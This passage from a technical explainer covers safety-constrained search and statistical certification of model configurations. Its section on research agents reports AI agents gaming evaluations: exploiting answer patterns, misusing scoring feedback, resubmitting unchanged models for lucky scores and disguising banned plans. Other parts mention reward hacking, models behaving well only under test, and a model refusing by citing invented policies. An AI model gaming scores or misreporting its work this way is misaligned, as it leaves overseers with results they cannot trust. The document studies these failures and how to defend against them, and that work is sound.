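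In another experiment, data alone achieved much more. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data, but not new training methods, for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Both figures come from the kind of audit that the agent was optimising, so the comparison may favour the agent's model. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

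### When research agents game the score

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

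If a weak model is right 60% of the time, a strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, and a method gets the strong model to 75%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents were free to invent methods, so the gain came from much more than better hyperparameter values.

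The agents also tried to game the evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent found a pattern in the answers to mathematics problems and ignored the weak teacher. On a task that involved judging whether code was correct, another ran the code. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues add that agents misused feedback from the scoring server to keep lucky runs and to work out some of the correct labels.

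The researchers had not predicted any of this. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of search, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully.

Even a test on different data could miss the shortcuts. The researchers had included harder or differently sourced problems to catch them, but in mathematics and coding the patterns behind the shortcuts also held in those problems. They recommend searching on several datasets and testing the result on entirely new ones. The best method from the chat task passed such a test, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers retuned the hyperparameters for each new task, so these figures don't show that the original settings would transfer.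 One of the top methods brought no significant improvement when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

The August study had stronger protections. Agents submitted trained models instead of answers, and the operating system kept the held-out data in an account they couldn't read. After the runs, another AI monitor read the agents' actions and reasoning and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, none of which became a reported result. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan.

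The 2.4% rate is encouraging, but it counts only what the monitor caught. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The code checks had also blocked many opportunities to cheat. Cheating can be far more common when a shortcut is available. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading agents three machine learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set. The agents exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, and the average stayed above 50% even with instructions not to cheat.

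A hidden test therefore offers better protection than an instruction, but only while its results stay out of the selection score. Statistical rules can limit the damage from reusing a hidden test. The August study used visible benchmark scores to guide the agents' search, a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and an audit as the final check. The audit is kept separate for the same reason as keeping a misalignment detector out of training. Anthropic also wants people to inspect the methods, since a shortcut can work on hidden data that have the same flaw as the visible data. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to improve and a team has no hidden test to run.

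## Search with safety constraints and statistical guarantees

A team that can measure safety still has to decide how a search should use the measurements. The search can subtract a penalty for unsafe answers from its main score, reject every configuration that breaks a safety limit, or collect the configurations with the best trade-offs between safety and the main score and let a person choose. Some methods also account for random error in the measurements and certify, with a stated chance of error, that a configuration meets its safety limit.

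### Weighted sums, hard limits and trade-off curves

Suppose a search has found three configurations of a chat model. The last two columns give a weighted sum, which is helpfulness minus a multiple of the unsafe percentage.

| Configuration | Helpfulness | Unsafe answers | Weighted sum, multiplier 2 | Weighted sum, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1% | 68 | 67 |
| B | 78 | 3% | 72 | 69 |
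| C | 90 | 8% | 74 | 66 |

With a multiplier of 2, the search picks C because its 12 extra points of helpfulness outweigh the penalty for 5 extra points of unsafe answers. With a multiplier of 3, it picks B, but if C's helpfulness rose to 94, C would score 70 and win again without being any safer. A hard limit of 5% unsafe answers rules out C however helpful it becomes, so the search picks B.

A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. If B's helpfulness were 74, it would beat A only with a multiplier below 2 and C only with one above 3.2, so no multiplier would select it, but the hard limit still would. With a hard limit, however, the search ignores any safety beyond what the limit requires. If A's helpfulness were 77 and B's were unchanged, the search would still choose B, which would be one point more helpful but give three times as many unsafe answers.

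The third approach keeps every configuration that no other configuration beats on both measures. This set is called the Pareto front, and it includes A, B and C. A person can then see how much safety is lost with each gain in helpfulness and decide whether the gain is worth it, without setting a multiplier or limit in advance.

Weighted sums also appear inside training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. A separate model looks for low-reward answers, and the new term makes the main model less likely to give them. In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of offensive words. Their method made that probability much lower than ordinary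 training did, with nearly identical average reward. A search that tuned the new term's weight to maximize average reward would therefore have barely favored safer values.

### When a search exploits the safety filter

A hard limit prevents a search from trading safety for helpfulness only if the safety measure is correct. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested what happens when the measure is wrong. For each of 714 harmful prompts, they sampled up to 256 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, removed those that the classifier Llama Guard labeled unsafe, and selected the remaining answer that a reward model scored highest. They then evaluated that answer with a different classifier.

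The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% of those that passed the filter, with one answer per prompt, to 13.4% of those the reward model selected, with 256 answers per prompt. At 256, no safe answer passed the filter on 1.6% of prompts, but on 11.7% the reward model scored an unsafe answer above every safe one. Using a different reward model with the same answers and filter lowered the unsafe rate at 256 to 6.8%. A filter's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how safe the selected answers will be.

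Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will be one of these at least 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 at least 99% of the time. Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the choice can favour high scores. It reduced the problem with the first reward model, but with the second it gave 8.7% unsafe answers, more than taking the top-scoring answer did.

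A search over configurations can fail in the same way as the experiment's search over answers. If a safety test wrongly passes a few configurations that are more helpful because they comply with harmful requests, a search for the most helpful configuration within the safety limit will tend to pick one of them. Checking the chosen configuration with a different safety test is more useful than tightening the limit on the faulty one.

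### Holding KL divergence at a target

Some methods let people set a limit and automate only the setting that enforces it. The first paper to apply RLHF to language models did this for the KL coefficient β, as Lambert explains. The team chose a target KL divergence, and after each update a feedback rule compared the current divergence with it:

e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

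new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

For example, suppose the target is 6, the current divergence is 9 and β is 0.05. The error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.051. If the divergence later falls to 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because of this cap, β needs about 35 updates to double. An older version of the rule doubled or halved β when the divergence was too far from the target.

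Unlike a search that ranks values of β by proxy reward, the controller does not favor lower values because they raise reward. It also brings runs with different seeds to the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. But it does not correct a bad target. In the earlier invented example of reinforcement learning, a target of 245 instead of 55 would lose almost half of the gain in gold reward. Someone has to use gold scores to find the better target. According to Lambert, teams that keep the penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β.

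Even a good KL target limits only the average drift on the training prompts. If a model changed drastically on one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 50, the average would rise by just 0.005. The controller would barely react, even though the change could be a harmful response to a rare trigger. It also doesn't measure drift on kinds of prompt that are missing from training. "Catastrophic Goodhart" also found that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can exploit rare errors at almost any KL target.

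### Lagrange multipliers

Safe reinforcement learning often uses a similar rule to limit harm directly. People define a cost, such as the number of collisions per episode, and set a limit on its average. The agent then maximises reward − m · (cost − limit), where m is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training:

new m = max(0, m + step size · (cost − limit))

The multiplier rises while the agent's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. If training settles, either the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero because the agent stays within the limit without a penalty. A weighted sum uses a fixed multiplier, but this one adjusts until the agent meets the limit, so people choose an acceptable cost instead of how much weight to give cost relative to reward.

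Training may not settle, though, because the multiplier responds to past violations and the agent takes time to respond to the multiplier. For example, suppose a simplified agent starts with a cost of 9, a limit of 5 and a multiplier of 2, which is just enough to hold the cost steady. In each round, the multiplier changes by a quarter of the cost's excess over the limit, and the cost then falls by the penalty weight minus 2. In the last column, the penalty weight also includes half of the current excess, so it responds immediately.

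| Round | Cost with the multiplier alone | Cost with an immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

With the multiplier alone, the cost swings down and back up. It averages 4.8 over the 12 rounds, which meets the limit, but it exceeds the limit in six of them. Adding the immediate response damps the swings. Lambert traces the full version of this remedy to 2020 work by Stooke and colleagues, which used a PID controller to adjust the multiplier. PID controllers, common in engineering, respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the direction the error is moving.

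The earlier studies of safety during training report mixed results for such methods. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the method that exceeded its safety limit adjusted its penalty as it learned, but both Lagrange methods in *CRAX* usually stayed closer to their budgets than P3O did. A team that can't accept violations during training shouldn't rely on a multiplier alone.

The limit also applies only to the specified cost. An agent that avoids collisions by blocking a corridor has a cost of zero unless someone counts blocked corridors. If an agent drives carefully only in places it recognises as test tracks, the recorded cost will be low and the multiplier will fall.

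### Certifying a configuration with Learn then Test

None of these methods allows for luck when a search compares many measured failure rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the problem into a series of statistical tests:

1. The team lists the candidate configurations and sets a limit on the failure rate, here 5%. It also sets the acceptable chance of certifying any configuration that breaks the limit, here 5% as well.
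2. It runs every configuration on prompts that played no part in training or in drawing up the list.
3. For each configuration it calculates a p-value. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a p-value of 0.01 or less would occur at most 1% of the time.
4. It certifies the configurations whose p-values are low enough. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of configurations.
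5. It deploys any certified configuration it likes, such as the most helpful one. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

If a configuration fails on a share r of n prompts, and r is below the limit a, Hoeffding's bound gives a p-value of exp(−2n(a − r)²). With 100 configurations, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005.

| Prompts | Measured failure rate | p-value | Passes if it is the only candidate | Passes as one of 100 |
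|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.45 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.007 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.0003 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts and 100 candidates, the team can't use Hoeffding's bound to certify even a configuration that never fails. This is mostly because the bound is loose, since it has to hold for any score between 0 and 1. When each answer either fails or doesn't, the team can use exact binomial probabilities instead. For 30 failures in 1,000, these give a p-value of about 0.0013, which is low enough to certify a configuration from a list of up to 39 but not from a list of 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a bound that gives about 0.0035 for the same result, so a single configuration chosen in advance would pass easily.

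The method would also have caught the lucky winner in the earlier example of 100 equally safe configurations. Its exact p-value of 0.009 would be convincing if only one configuration had been tested, but it is far above the threshold of 0.0005.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares Learn then Test with ordinary tuning over 100 random splits of the data, allowing a 20% chance of error. On an image classifier with 12 configurations, ordinary tuning exceeded the error limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test in 3%. On a wireless network scheduler with 256 configurations, ordinary tuning exceeded the limit in 66% of runs and Learn then Test in none.

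In the image experiment, the top choice under both methods was the configuration with the lowest measured error, which always has the lowest p-value too. On the same data, Learn then Test could therefore only select the same configuration as the ordinary search or select none, so its advantage can only have come from abstaining. Farzaneh and Simeone don't report how often it abstained. Abstaining is often the right decision for a safety setting, but it leaves the team without a configuration to deploy.

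The guarantee assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same population as the prompts the system will later receive. Suppose a certified configuration fails on 3% of familiar prompts and 40% of a new kind of attack. If the new attack grows to 10% of the relevant traffic, the overall failure rate rises to 6.7%, but the certificate does not reflect the change. The certificate can also understate the failure rate if a model recognises test prompts and behaves better on them. More test prompts of the same kind would lower the p-value but would not correct either problem.

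When a search tunes a setting such as β, each candidate is a separately trained model, so its certificate covers that model and not models from other training runs with the same β.

### Getting more from the same prompts

Bonferroni is needlessly conservative when the team already knows which settings are likely to be safest. With a refusal threshold, a stricter value always lets fewer harmful requests through. The team can therefore start with the strictest threshold, loosen it one step at a time and stop at the first one that fails the test. Each test can use the full 5% level because an error can occur only if the first threshold in the sequence that breaks the limit passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

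Conformal risk control uses the same ordering but gives a weaker guarantee. It picks the loosest threshold for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the limit. The next harmful prompt is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 risk scores, so this rule keeps the chance of missing it within the limit.

With 1,000 harmful prompts, a 5% limit and exact p-values, the three rules work out as follows.

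| Rule | Most misses allowed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test with Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 28 | At least a 95% chance that every certified threshold meets the limit |
| Learn then Test in a fixed order | 38 | The same |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | A miss rate within the limit on average over repeated calibrations |

If the scores have no ties, a threshold chosen by conformal risk control has a true miss rate above the 5% limit almost half the time, because only the average over many calibrations has to meet the limit. That may be acceptable for a filter that a team recalibrates every day, but Learn then Test is the better choice for one that stays in place for a year. Conformal risk control also needs a failure rate that moves in one direction as the setting changes, which a team can't assume for temperature or β.

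Most systems need several limits, such as one on missed harmful requests and another on refusals of harmless ones. Learn then Test calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, since a configuration is unacceptable if it breaks even one. In the wireless example, certifying the delay for only one class of traffic left the other class over its limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which class was certified.

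A long list of candidates makes it harder to certify any of them, so Pareto Testing splits the data in two. It uses one half to find the Pareto front and order its configurations from most to least likely to meet the limits. It then tests them in that order on the other half and stops at the first failure. The person choosing sees only the certified configurations. In the wireless example, the method kept both delays within their limits.

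Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a case that resembles a safety filter. Their image classifier had one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for how many possible labels to give the rest. They limited wrongful rejections to 5% and missing correct labels to 1%, and allowed a 10% chance of breaking either limit. The most efficient version of their method broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 data splits, as allowed, and the filter rejected over 99% of images from a different collection. The guarantee covered wrongful rejections of familiar images but not the 99% rejection rate, which was measured on one kind of unfamiliar image and might not hold for other kinds that attackers would look for.

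Learn then Test normally requires the team to fix the number of prompts in advance, because checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good invalidates ordinary p-values. Adaptive Learn then Test, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, removes this requirement by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Each configuration starts with a stake of 1. With a 5% limit on failures, each safe answer might multiply the stake by 1.02 and each failure by 0.62. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the stake stays the same on average (0.95 × 1.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 1), and if the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

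If a configuration breaks the limit, the chance that its stake ever reaches 2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000. The team can test 100 configurations and certify each one as soon as its stake reaches 2,000, and the chance of wrongly certifying any of them is at most 5%. A configuration with a true failure rate of 3% would typically need about 1,560 prompts to be certified. The method can also spend more prompts on the configurations that are doing well. In a test with 20 wireless configurations, it took about 335 trials to find half as many reliable ones as uniform testing found in 2,000.

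An AI judge can label far more answers than people can, but its mistakes would undermine any of these certificates. Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge's estimate. The earlier configuration gives unsafe answers to 6% of dangerous prompts, but the faulty judge flags only about 3% of 20,000 answers. People then label another 1,000 answers and find 6% unsafe, while the judge flags 3% of the same answers. Adding this 3-point gap to the judge's first estimate gives about 6%, so the configuration no longer appears to meet a 5% limit.

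The correction has its own margin of error, about half a percentage point here, which the full method takes into account. The correction can't fix errors that people share with the judge. If the unsafe answers contain subtle code flaws that neither the people nor the judge notice, the configuration will still pass.

### Searching without unsafe trials

Learn then Test may run many unsafe configurations before it rejects them. This does little harm when a chat model answers stored test prompts, but it is unacceptable if each trial involves a robot near people or a filter on live traffic. Safe Bayesian optimisation therefore also restricts which configurations the search may try.

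The search begins with at least one configuration that the team already knows to be safe. Alongside the usual model of the selection score, it fits a second model that predicts each configuration's failure rate and the uncertainty of that prediction. It may try only configurations whose failure rate is within the limit even under a pessimistic prediction. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar configurations, so the set of permitted configurations gradually grows.

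Suppose a team has measured a failure rate of 2% at a refusal threshold of 0.50, and the limit is 5%. The pessimistic prediction of the failure rate might be 4.2% at 0.55 and 6.1% at 0.60, so the search may try 0.55 but not 0.60. If the measured failure rate at 0.55 is 2.6%, the pessimistic prediction at 0.60 might drop to 4.5%, so the search can try 0.60 next. An ordinary search could have gone straight from 0.50 to 0.90.

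The protection depends on how smoothly the failure rate changes. If many harmful requests have risk scores just above 0.55, moving the threshold to 0.60 could let them all through, even if the model predicted a small change. The smoothness assumption is also a hyperparameter, and the team can't tune it by trial and error without risking the failures it wants to avoid. The search may also miss a better safe configuration if unsafe ones separate it from the starting point.

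Rare harms are also hard to rule out on live traffic. If the limit is one failure in 1,000, an exact test needs about 3,000 relevant requests to certify a threshold at the 5% level, even if none of them fails. For most language-model settings, offline tests on stored prompts are a better first step. Safe Bayesian optimisation is more useful for physical systems, where behaviour is often smoother and each trial can cause real damage. It can't protect against a harm that the team doesn't measure, a sudden change in users' requests, or a model that behaves well only during trials.

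### Stopping before reward hacking sets in

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for selecting among a model's answers, uses a sample with both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and estimates the gold reward g(u) at each percentile. The highest proxy percentile among n answers has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gold reward is the average of g(u) under that density. HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of the expected gold reward with respect to n is zero.

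Suppose the gold reward equals u for the lower 90% of answers and zero for the top 10%, which exploit a flaw in the proxy. The expected gold reward is then n/(n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹.

| Answers sampled (n) | Expected proxy percentile | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.98 | Below 0.01 |

The slope is zero at n = 2.6, which HedgeTune rounds to 3. A search on the proxy score would keep raising n.

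Khalaf and colleagues also tested the idea with trained reward models. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, a gold model trained on human preferences, and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, they could find a setting near the peak. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold reward from the start, the best choice was to pick an answer at random.

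They also propose setting the number of answers to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the rewards are converted to percentiles, the result nearly matches the exact RLHF solution, with a KL divergence gap of at most 0.007 at the same expected reward. A team could use this to preview several values of β by sampling, before training a model with any of them. The preview would describe the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach.

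HedgeTune gives a best estimate without stating the chance of error. The estimate depends on the prompts and gold scores in its sample, so a different mix of prompts could move the peak. In the experiment where a model learned to refuse requests by citing invented policies, the gold score kept rising as the answers became useless. With a gold judge like that, HedgeTune would find no peak and recommend stronger selection. A team could use Learn then Test to check its chosen n and a few lower values, with fresh prompts and a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests.
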